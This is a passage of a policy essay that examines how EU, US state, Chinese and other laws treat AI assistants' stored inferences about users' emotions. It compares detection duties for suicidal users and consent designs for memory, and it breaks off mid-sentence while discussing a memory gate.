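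Anthropic's opt-in for sensitive topics broadly matches this structure. OpenAI's practice is harder to defend. Dash and colleagues found health information in many users' saved memories, most of which ChatGPT had written without being asked. Typing something into a private chat does not make it public or give explicit consent to store it. OpenAI would have to show that its European users gave such consent in some other way, or that another exception applied.

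The same problem is worse for safety notes. A safety summary of what Tomas wrote on Sunday is very likely health data, and he can't refuse it. The GDPR has an exception for protecting someone's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and Tomas seems capable, since he is typing. Another exception covers matters of substantial public interest, but it needs a basis in EU or national law. Safety notes may therefore have one of the weakest legal cases, even though their ethical case is the strongest. Parliament and the member states could fix that by writing an exception for them.

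Regulators have yet to apply any of these rules to an assistant's memory. The closest case concerns Replika, a companion chatbot. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined its San Francisco-based maker, Luka, €5 million. The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data before February 2023, when the authority first intervened, and that its privacy notice was inadequate. Luka also claimed to exclude minors but had no system to check users' ages. Because these were failures of basic compliance, the authority didn't need to decide whether a companion's record of its user's moods is health data. The decision does show that the GDPR can apply to a companion chatbot whose maker is based outside the EU.

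### The Digital Omnibus

Three pending proposals could change these rules. The first is the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. Its AI Act part is the regulation that delayed the high-risk duties, while the part that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation.

A leaked draft of the Omnibus Package would have restricted special category data to information that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, this would have removed the protection from inferences while keeping it for explicit statements. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gave the example of a courier company that uses an employee's phone data to notice his regular lunchtime visits to a clinic. Under the draft, the company could have stored what it inferred from these visits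 for use in decisions about his promotion.

A draft change to the scope of sensitive data under the GDPR would have required an assistant to get explicit consent to store "Petra says she has depression" but not "Petra seems depressed", even though the second is less reliable and she never chose to disclose it. The Commission removed the change before publishing its proposal. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that the head of the EU's umbrella group of data protection authorities was "quite relieved".

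Several smaller changes survived. A paper by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, describes two of them. One would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, and the other would create an exception to Article 9 for the same purpose. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the data protection authorities understand this exception to cover "incidental or residual" sensitive data and want its scope clarified.

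That clarification matters for memory. The exception makes sense for a company that tries to keep health details out of its training data and misses a few. A note about Petra's hopelessness is neither incidental nor residual if the assistant saved it in order to use it. But companies could cite the word "operate" to argue that the exception covers such notes, unless the final text excludes deliberate storage.

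The member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. This matters little for assistants, because a company that stores notes under Petra's account can identify her under either definition. The rules on training AI models are more relevant. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states would allow training on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, with a right to object. He expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides must negotiate a final text.

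### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, keep the substance of the old rules, and add nearly twenty new obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome its rules on manipulative interfaces and addictive design as significant ideas, but question their scope and coherence.

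The proposal would regulate how companies treat consumers and leave the storage of notes about users' emotions to the GDPR. It could make the insurance pitch easier to challenge, and the messages companion apps use to keep users from leaving seem a natural target for rules on addictive design. Its effect on chatbots will depend largely on whether the final definitions count what a chatbot says as part of a product's design, as they would a flashing button.

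Critics want the Act to go further. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it still leaves too much of the work of protection to users. The European Policy Centre wants the Act to restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. Such a rule would reduce the incentive to exploit emotional profiles without requiring regulators to prove that a particular advertisement had manipulated anyone.

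### The EU KIDS Act

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, comes closest to a rule on stored emotional inferences, though only for people under 18. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes two duties in Article 14 for companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Their systems also could not, by default, use information or analysis from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety required it.

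The second duty would treat minors' typed and spoken sadness the same way, because it covers any analysis of earlier conversations, whatever its source. It would also cover much that is unrelated to feelings, so a 15-year-old's assistant would start each chat without information about her nut allergy or her place in the French textbook, unless a safety reason applied or she changed the default.

According to Roeingh's summary, the Commission reasons that persistent memory accumulates sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns. Memory plainly does accumulate sensitive information. Trials of AI memory in adults offer little support for the claim that it reinforces harmful patterns, but waiting for a trial with children would leave the current default in place until then. Roeingh also points out that warmth and agreeableness can come from a model's training, which Article 14 does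 not expressly address.

The safety exception covers cases like Tomas's, and Roeingh gives a similar example involving a child. But an assistant can use Sunday's message on Monday only if the company has kept it, and on Sunday nobody knows which remarks will matter. A company could keep a short extract when a message suggests danger, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries, but it would miss some hints. It could instead keep every child's conversations in full and search them when something alarming comes up, but that archive would hold far more of what children say about their feelings than the Commission's reasoning can justify.

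## What do the laws of the United States, China and other countries require?

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so the protection for an AI assistant's stored notes about a user's feelings depends largely on which state the user lives in. Several states and China have also passed laws that require companies to notice when users are in distress, which companies can't do without inferring something about how those users feel.

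### When a conclusion counts as personal data

The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, is unusually explicit about inferences. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes" and several other characteristics. "User is an anxious person" fits that description closely. As Loomba and Leong point out, the law can therefore regulate what an assistant concludes about a user as much as what the user said. In 2022 the state's attorney general issued an opinion that people's right to see their data covers inferences a business generates itself.

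The act doesn't require a company to ask Petra before writing the note. It mostly gives her rights she can use afterwards, such as seeing the note and demanding a correction. If the note concerns her health, she can also tell the company to limit its use. Her right to deletion is less certain, because that right covers data the business collected "from the consumer", and a company could argue that it produced the conclusion itself. The state's privacy agency and attorney general can seek up to about $2,700 per violation, or about $8,000 if the violation is intentional or involves a child. Petra can sue only over certain data breaches.

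Washington State is much stricter about health information. Its My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", for instance by machine learning. If Petra lived in Seattle and her assistant concluded from her late-night questions that she had insomnia, that conclusion would be health data.

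The act defines "collect" to include inferring and retaining data, so the company must justify both drawing the conclusion and keeping it. It needs Petra's consent for a specified purpose, unless it needs the data to provide something she has asked for. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The attorney general can enforce the act, and Petra can sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act.

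The act doesn't settle where ordinary unhappiness becomes a mental health matter, so it is as unclear in Seattle as in Vienna whether a note like "dreads Mondays" counts as health data. The act also excludes people acting as employees, whereas EU law is strictest in the workplace. Petra would therefore have no claim under the act if her employer's assistant kept notes on her mood.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its regulator interprets the rules on sensitive inferences differently. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, an inference about health is special category data, which is subject to stricter rules, if it is reasonably certain. An educated guess is not, unless the organisation means to treat the person differently because of it. The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, protects inferences about health even if they are wrong. The British exception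 probably matters more for assistants than the rule does, because a company stores "may be depressed" so that the assistant will reply differently, which should bring even a guess under the stricter rules.

In October 2022, the UK Information Commissioner's Office warned organisations against software that analyses emotions from biometric signals such as facial expressions, gaze and heartbeat. Stephen Bonner, a deputy commissioner, said such technology might not work yet, "or indeed ever". The warning did not cover notes drawn from typed messages.

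Singapore has relied mostly on advice, such as the health ministry's caution that chatbots don't replace qualified professionals. Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, cites a survey in which 10% of adults there reported using chatbots for emotional support or mental-health help, rising to 16% among those aged 21 to 35. Chesterman argues for "inference protection", under which regulators would ask whether a company drew a sensitive inference, whether it needed to, and whether it used the result to shape the person's behaviour. Washington State's law already includes a necessity test, but only for health inferences. None of these privacy laws depends mainly on whether an inference changed what someone did.

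### Illinois and the sound of a voice

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act covers voiceprints, fingerprints and face scans. Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing why it is collecting the voiceprint and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. It must destroy the voiceprint once the purpose for collecting it has been met, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one award for repeated collection by the same method.

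A voiceprint is something like a template that could pick Petra out from other speakers, so a recording of her shaky voice is not in itself a voiceprint. Software that measures pitch and hesitation to infer sadness may never create a voiceprint. Even if it did, the text note "Sounded upset on 10 March" would probably fall outside the act, which covers information based on a voiceprint only if the company uses that information to identify someone. The act could therefore make a company careful about how it analyses voices without restricting the resulting note.

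Illinois restricts therapists more directly, with a 2025 law on AI in psychotherapy that bars licensed professionals from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. The state has no rule this strict for general assistants like Petra's, even though a therapist could catch the software's mistakes and nobody checks Petra's assistant.

### Duties to notice distress

New York was the first state to regulate AI companions, with a law in force since November 2025. A company that offers one must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service. The law's definition of emotion recognition is broader than the EU AI Act's in that it includes software that interprets feelings in text. However, New York uses the term only to describe which products count as companions and doesn't restrict inferring users' emotions.

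The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

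Twelve such state laws existed by the middle of 2026, including New York's and California's, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). All twelve require a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The laws in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people. The table compares four of the state laws with China's measures. The details for Oregon and Washington State come from Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

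| Law | In force | What the company must notice | What it must publish or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | No regular report |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Its procedure, and from July 2027 the yearly number of crisis referrals |
| China's measures | July 2026 | Extreme emotions, danger to life, major financial loss, signs of dependence | Safety assessments, at launch and at certain sizes |
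| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Suicidal thoughts or intent, and self-harm | Its procedure and the yearly number of referrals |
| Washington State, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including eating disorders | Its procedure and the yearly number of referrals |

None of the four states requires companies to report on individuals, and California and Oregon forbid them to include personal information in their reports. A company can produce the yearly figure by counting how many times its chatbot recommends a crisis line, without recording who received the recommendation.

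The final California law requires companies to count only crisis referrals. That number is not very informative, because a company whose chatbot mentions a crisis line at every sad remark could report the same number as one with many users in real danger. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits and counts of how often companies detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself.

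### Memory as part of the definition

In several states, whether these duties apply depends partly on an assistant's memory. Oregon defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by keeping information from earlier sessions to personalise its replies, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. New York's definition is very similar. An assistant that stored nothing between sessions would therefore fall outside both laws, even if people often confided in it.

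This is a sensible way to find the products most likely to foster attachment, but it also gives companies a reason to remove features that might help someone after a crisis. If an assistant with memory asks Tomas unprompted how he has been since Sunday, it meets one of the criteria for a companion in Oregon. Washington State goes further for minors by requiring operators to prevent chatbots from prompting a user to return for emotional support as a way of prolonging an emotional relationship. The rule is aimed at chatbots that try to keep users attached, but a cautious company might also drop a message checking on a teenager the day after a crisis.

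Whether ChatGPT or Claude counts as a companion is unclear. California's definition covers systems that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over time, and Gluck notes that this may include general-purpose tools. Oregon's definition is narrower because it covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship. Most of these laws exempt business software, but that exemption may be hard to apply to Petra's assistant, which she uses to draft emails in the morning and to talk about her dread of work at night.

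### China's measures

China has some of the most detailed rules on emotional interaction with AI. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists work assistants, customer service and educational tools among the exclusions, as long as they don't offer such interaction.

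The earlier draft, Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), directly required providers to infer users' emotions. Article 11 required them to be able to recognise a user's state and to assess the user's emotions and how dependent they were on the service. If a user explicitly talked of suicide, a human had to take over the conversation.

The final text drops this wording. According to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 13 instead requires providers to identify risks to users promptly while protecting their privacy. A provider that discovers extreme swings of emotion must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly in mortal danger or has suffered a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.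 If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, Article 18 requires the provider to give a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI.

The change may be small in practice, because software has to analyse ordinary emotions to find extreme ones. Providers must still be able to warn users about dependence, and must explain in their safety assessments how they identify people in extreme situations. But they no longer have to rate every user's feelings, which makes it easier to defend a system that looks only for signs of danger and discards everything else.

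Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for defining vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and propose adding mental condition. This would direct protection to people who need it at any age. But unless users declared their condition themselves, providers would have to make the kind of inference that the final text made less explicit.

Article 16 requires providers to encrypt conversation records and control access to them. Providers may not give the records to third parties unless the law allows it or the user clearly agrees. Users can copy or delete their chat history. Providers need separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information from these chats, unless another law provides otherwise. The draft would have required separate consent for training on any of the chats, so providers now have more freedom to train on a mention of a bad mood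 than on an account of depression.

China's measures set no time limit on an emotional profile and don't forbid providers from using one for personalisation. They do forbid providers from making users emotionally dependent by pandering to them, or psychologically manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. The highest fine, 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. Damages for thirty violations of California's law could reach the same amount. Chinese authorities can also shut down a service, which is a more serious threat to providers than the fine.

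### Tomas in Seattle

From January 2027, Washington State will have one law that requires companion chatbots to identify suicidal thoughts and another that restricts inferences about mental health. Suppose Tomas lives in Seattle and his assistant counts as a companion chatbot. On Sunday night he tells it that his family would be better off without him.

The chatbot law requires the operator to have reasonable methods for recognising such a message and to refer Tomas to a crisis line. Recognising it means inferring something about his mental health, which counts as collection under the health data law. The two laws are probably compatible here, because an operator cannot legally offer a companion chatbot without this safeguard. It therefore has a strong argument that detection is necessary to provide the service Tomas asked for.

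The argument is weaker by Monday, because the chatbot law doesn't mention keeping Sunday's message and the health data law counts retaining it as collection too. The operator would have to show that Tomas consented, or that a safe chatbot needs the record for at least a day or two. The second claim seems right for a medication question but is harder to make if Tomas has turned memory off. No court can have ruled on this, because the chatbot law isn't yet in force.

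The chatbot law leaves the operator to decide whether to keep Sunday's message. An operator that keeps nothing may comply fully and still fail Tomas. His question on Monday about sleeping tablets expresses no suicidal thought, so it triggers no referral. The law also requires reasonable measures against descriptions of how to commit self-harm, but stating a maximum dose may not count as such a description.

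California has a milder form of the same tension. Its privacy act doesn't require consent before a company infers distress, so the operator can follow SB 243 without much difficulty. Users may then ask to see what the operator concluded about them.

### Does any law require storage across sessions?

None of the companion laws described here expressly requires a company to store inferences about a user's emotions for later sessions. In most cases, a company can comply through detection at the time of the message. Three provisions still put some pressure on companies to keep a record.

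Oregon's law requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, for a user who "continues to express" suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral. A chatbot can detect this within one conversation without stored memory. But if Tomas repeats Sunday's remark in a new chat on Tuesday, a system without a record will treat it as the first time and offer the same phone number again. A clinician would regard Tuesday's remark as a continuation, but the law doesn't specify whether remarks in separate chats count. Gluck points out that it also doesn't explain what the further intervention should be.

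California's requirement for evidence-based measurement may also call for information about the user's past, since clinicians who assess suicide risk commonly ask about the past month as well as the present. A chatbot could meet the requirement by asking the user, which is probably more reliable than searching old chats for hints and requires no profile.

China's rule on excessive dependence comes closest to requiring providers to keep a user's history. Providers must also remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use, but a simple timer can do that. The timer would never go off for someone who talks to a companion for 90 minutes every night, so a provider needs several weeks of records to notice that habit. Dates and durations might be enough, without any note of what the user felt, although long use alone doesn't prove dependence. Under China's cybersecurity law, providers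 must keep network logs for at least six months, but those logs record how a system operates and need not include anyone's feelings.

The Chinese draft would have gone further. As worded, its Article 23 required a provider that found a major safety risk in a user to restrict or end that person's service, save the relevant records and report to the authorities. The equivalent article in the final measures still requires records, but it covers major risks in the service, so providers no longer have to keep what would have amounted to a file on a troubled person.

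Lawsuits may encourage more storage than the detection duties do. According to Mondaq, users injured by a violation of Washington State's chatbot law can recover their losses, and a court may increase the award to as much as three times the damages, with a cap of $25,000. An operator facing such a claim would want proof that its chatbot had referred that user to a crisis line. A yearly total of referrals would not provide this, so the operator has a reason to keep individual records even though no regulator has asked for them. Each record of a referral also reveals that the chatbot judged the user to be at risk.

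### Can federal law override the states?

Congress hasn't replaced the states' chatbot laws. In December 2025, President Trump warned states against regulating AI, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. As of late October 2026, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

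Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The proposal would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state law requiring companies to refer suicidal users to a crisis line might well survive, because it concerns how a finished product behaves. A company could argue that such a law does target development, because the only way to change the product's behaviour is to retrain the model. General privacy laws such as California's would be harder to challenge this way, because they cover every kind of business.

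For now, the main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, an online therapy company, to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. By the same reasoning, it could act against an AI company that promised not to store health details and then stored them. The FTC would have a harder case against a company that had made no promise, because it would have to show that the practice was unfair.

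In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement, and use or share personal information from users' conversations. The answers could reveal a good deal about emotional profiles. But the inquiry is a study with no specific law-enforcement purpose, and DLA Piper (2025) observes that such studies often take years to produce a report.

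In a separate investigation, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations after a series of safety incidents, and that it also asked for marketing materials and documents on the companies' privacy policies. The same week, eight states sued OpenAI, seeking penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The main issue is safety, particularly children's safety, but any safeguards the court orders could also affect what ChatGPT remembers.

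Congress has also focused on children. The U.S. Senate's *To require the creation of family accounts for children* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would require family accounts for children who use chatbots and parental consent for teenagers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, finds that state and federal chatbot bills rarely contain specific language on privacy. He describes one exception, a model bill from the Consumer Federation of America that dozens of campaign groups have endorsed. It covers the use of chatbot inferences for advertising and the classification of a user's personality without the user's express request. In Petra's case, "User is an anxious person" is a classification she didn't ask for.

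## Is asking users to opt in enough?

If Petra's assistant had asked her before saving "User is anxious about work", storing the note would be easier to justify legally. Explicit consent is the usual basis for storing such data under the GDPR, and Washington State's health data law also depends largely on consent. Whether Petra would be better off depends on what the company asked her and when it asked.

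### What Petra would have to see

An opt-in for stored emotional inferences could look like this:

> Keep notes about how you seem to feel? This is off, and the rest of memory works without it.
>
> Example: if you write "I can't face work again" on three evenings, the assistant might save "Seems anxious about work" and use it when you ask about your job.
>
> Keep notes / Don't keep notes

A good opt-in question for emotional inferences is separate from the one for general memory, so a user can let the assistant remember her nut allergy but refuse notes about her moods. It includes an example of an inference the assistant might store, because a phrase like "emotional insights" could mean almost anything. A company would be tempted to choose a flattering example, so a rule should require one that some users would dislike.

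Warning people may help, but the evidence is weak. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences that software had drawn from their own chat histories. Comfort averaged 1.7 out of 5 for inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, and 3.2 for those they found intrusive but had expected. Only 35 inferences fell into these two groups, and the researchers did not test a consent screen.

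Withdrawing consent should be as easy as giving it, so the option has to work where people will look for it. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people an assistant with ordinary memory controls and asked them to imagine they didn't want it to keep something they had told it. Only three found the memory settings unaided, and seven typed a request to forget into the chat. Typing "Stop keeping notes about my feelings" into the chat should therefore switch the feature off.

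| Design | What Petra can choose | When it asks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general memory switch | Everything or nothing | Often never, because it starts on | Keeping the allergy means accepting the moods |
| Separate opt-in for feelings | Allergy yes, moods no | Once | She agrees to notes she hasn't seen |
| Prompt before each note | Each sentence | Whenever the assistant wants to save one | It may ask while she is upset |

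People usually object to prompts because they are tiring. That objection is fair if users are asked about every note, since ChatGPT wrote 96% of the notes in Dash and colleagues' study without a detected request. Asking only about notes on feelings would interrupt users much less often, because most notes are about other things.

A more serious problem is that opt-in prompts can come at a bad time. Someone who writes at eleven at night that they can't face work isn't helped by being asked, "Save 'User is anxious about work'?" Prompts also suit only systems that write separate notes. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes software that continuously combines information from a user's conversations, so there may be no single sentence for the user to approve.

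### How much the screen decides

Companies have years of experience getting people to click "agree", mostly on cookie banners. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) found that moving the "reject all" button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Only 12.6% of the sites it examined showed "accept all" and "reject all" on the same page.

Suppose 50 in 100 people would agree on a neutral consent screen, and the placement of a button raises that by 22 percentage points, to 72. Nearly a third of those 72 people agreed because of the button's placement, and the company can't tell from its records which ones they are.

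Design can also push people towards refusing. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) found that people agreed in 53% of cases when screens were privacy-friendly, about 41 percentage points lower than in its first experiment. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusal. So the 53% figure doesn't measure true demand either, and no screen can measure a preference that people haven't formed.

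Apple's 2021 rule that apps must ask users before tracking them is a larger test of opt-in. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) describe it as effectively a shift from opt-out to opt-in in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* IT Brief UK reports average opt-in rates of just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany. Users gain less from ad tracking than from a helpful memory, so more of them might agree to let an assistant keep notes about their emotions. But a company that assumes all its users would want such notes is probably wrong about many of them.

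A regulator could judge a consent screen by whether users later remember their choice and would make it again. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy rules, reports that preselected choices increase consent but leave people less able to recall their choice and more likely to regret it. A company could ask a sample of users a week later whether they had agreed to let the assistant store inferences about their emotions, and whether they would agree again. If many had forgotten, thelesson would be that the consent screen had failed, even if its wording was clear.

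Enforcement changes consent screens, though slowly. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) tracked 2,400 websites for nine months and found that, after enforcement, "reject all" buttons became 9.3 percentage points more common and pre-ticked boxes 4.8 points less common.

### What people say about it

Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan led a survey of nearly 600 people in the United States about their comfort with software that infers emotions. *Feeling unheard* (2025), an article from the university's School of Information (UMSI), reports that comfort was low in all 11 settings, which ranged from border control to children's toys. It was highest in health care. The article emphasises that marginalised groups were less comfortable, but it also reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings such as job interviews and public spaces.

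In another study, *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi asked two groups of American adults, 300 and 385 people, to judge 56 scenarios. The scenarios combined two settings, two kinds of data and 14 purposes, all meant to benefit the worker or patient. Every scenario assumed that the person had consented and that the information would stay confidential. Participants still generally judged them unfavourably, so for many people a promise of consent wasn't enough.

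Monteiro's participants were much more comfortable with the inferences, rating their comfort 4.0 out of 5 on average. They reported more curiosity than distress, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Much of this gap comes from differences in who was asked and what they were asked about. Andalibi's studies covered employers, hospitals and border guards, who have power over the people they observe. Monteiro and colleagues asked ChatGPT users who had volunteered to upload their histories, and many of the inferences concerned interests or goals rather than moods. Tracking feelings seems less welcome. In a survey for *AnnoSense* (2025), a project on collecting emotion data, 62.7% of participants were reluctant to track their emotions with digital tools.

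People also tend to learn about an assistant's memory after it has already stored information about them. Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*, and most were unpleasantly surprised by what ChatGPT remembered about them.

### Can consent bear the weight?

Critics of opt-in say that Petra can't agree to conclusions she can't predict. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which personal details a language model could infer. On average, participants spotted the right detail 48% of the time, compared with 40% for guessing. They noticed only 21% of the clues to someone's occupation. When they rewrote a text to hide the detail, they succeeded 28% of the time. The details were facts such as age and location, so the study doesn't show how well people foresee inferences about mood. Unlike Petra,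 though, the participants knew there was something to find.

A patient can reasonably consent to a scan without knowing what it will find, because she knows what kind of thing it looks for and her doctor will tell her the result. An opt-in that shows an honest example of a stored inference can meet the first condition, but it meets the second only if the user can see what the assistant has concluded.

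A user might also opt in while upset. Xu and colleagues collected 179 incidents in which people wanted an AI to forget something, and some had said more than they intended while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. An assistant's manner can encourage oversharing. Cao, Laabadli and Xue (2026) interviewed 21 chatbot users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* and found that an AI's apparent understanding led to highly sensitive disclosures, even though most of the users thought the AI didn't really care.

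A company can largely avoid this by never asking in the middle of a conversation. It could ask in the settings or during set-up, and wait a day before a "yes" takes effect. A "no" should take effect at once.

Some critics would prefer a ban, which would remove the risk of users agreeing at a bad moment but also override adults who decided calmly that they want the assistant to remember. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own support chatbots, several participants wanted to remove negative conversations, one wanted to keep everything, and another wanted to block some memories for a while and restore them later. No single rule suits all of them. How much users lose under a ban depends on its scope. Someone who may still say "remember that my son died" loses much less than someone whose assistant must forget every feeling.

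Consent given for one use also tends to be extended to others. A user might agree to notes that make replies kinder, and a year later the company might want to use them to choose advertisements. Monteiro's participants rated their comfort at an average of 3.75 out of 5 when the AI platform used an inference to improve conversations, but 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside software used it to act on their behalf.

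Companies may also be tempted to predict consent instead of asking for it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains models to learn how people like their memories used, warns that a predicted preference isn't consent to collect or keep anything.

The opt-in screen should say how the assistant will use stored inferences about users' emotions, and the assistant should ask again before any new use. But users may click through the second request as quickly as the first, so opt-in also needs limits on use that apply whatever they choose.

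Asking users to opt in cannot get consent from people who never used the assistant. Suppose a user tells the assistant that she keeps snapping at her partner, and it stores "Partner may be depressed". It now holds an emotional inference about a man who may not know the assistant exists. Information about other people is common enough in stored notes to matter. Garimella found family details in 3.7% of the ChatGPT notes he analysed and names in 14.6%, though some of those names will be the users' own.

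Suppose Petra asks an AI assistant for advice about her relationship. Her partner can't opt in, so the assistant shouldn't store its guesses about what he feels. It should still be able to discuss him with her, because people discuss their relatives with friends and doctors without asking permission, and a rule against it would stop her getting advice about her own relationship. Giving that advice doesn't require storing guesses about him. If Petra has opted in, the assistant could store what it infers about her own feelings, such as "Petra is worried about snapping at her partner".

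### Confided at night, used at work

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* explains why one opt-in doesn't cover every use of a person's information. Under this theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Whether a flow fits those norms depends on whose information it is, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her panic attacks, but telling her employer the same facts would break the norms of medicine.

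Suppose Petra writes "I can't face work again" to her AI assistant at eleven at night, and the next morning her employer's software receives a note that she is anxious. This is a clear breach, even if she once accepted a general statement about sharing, because both the recipient and the terms have changed. More than half of large US employers already use software meant to infer employees' internal states, according to UMSI's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024). Workers have good reason to dislike this. *Emotion AI At Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) lists psychological harm, damaged reputations and lost autonomy among the software's effects.

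Now suppose nothing leaves her account. In the morning she asks the same assistant to help with a work email, and it softens the wording because of what she wrote at night. The same company has the information, but she confided it in one setting and the assistant is using it in another. Twelve of Monteiro's 18 participants objected to inferences being carried between settings like this. One of them used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember "any sort of emotional things".

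The answer from contextual integrity is less certain here, because people haven't settled what kind of setting a chat with an assistant is. One of Xu's participants compared AI to a stranger who knows everything, while another treated some emotional disclosures like diary entries, and the norms for strangers and diaries differ. Roemmich and Andalibi also argue that purpose should be a separate factor in the theory, because their participants judged otherwise similar scenarios differently when the inference had a different purpose. That seems right for Petra, who might welcome a gentler reply but resent advice to turn down a promotion, though both come from the same note.

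A cautious designer could keep emotional notes out of work tasks unless the user brings the subject up. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. One person had deliberately started a new conversation and didn't want an earlier personal problem to carry over into it. The same person wanted the assistant to ask before using a memory, while another cared more about being able to mark memories as outdated or wrong.

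### A gate in front of memory

Developers can also design software not to store most notes about users' emotions. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that adds information to a user's lasting profile only if a decision model is at least 80% confident that the user has either asked for it to be remembered or said outright that it is lastingly true of them. If a user says their snack budget is usually forty dollars but is sixty tonight, the assistant saves the forty to the profile and uses the sixty only for tonight's task.

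Nobody has tested the gate on feelings. Read literally, the rule would probably sort Petra's and Tomas's sentences like this:

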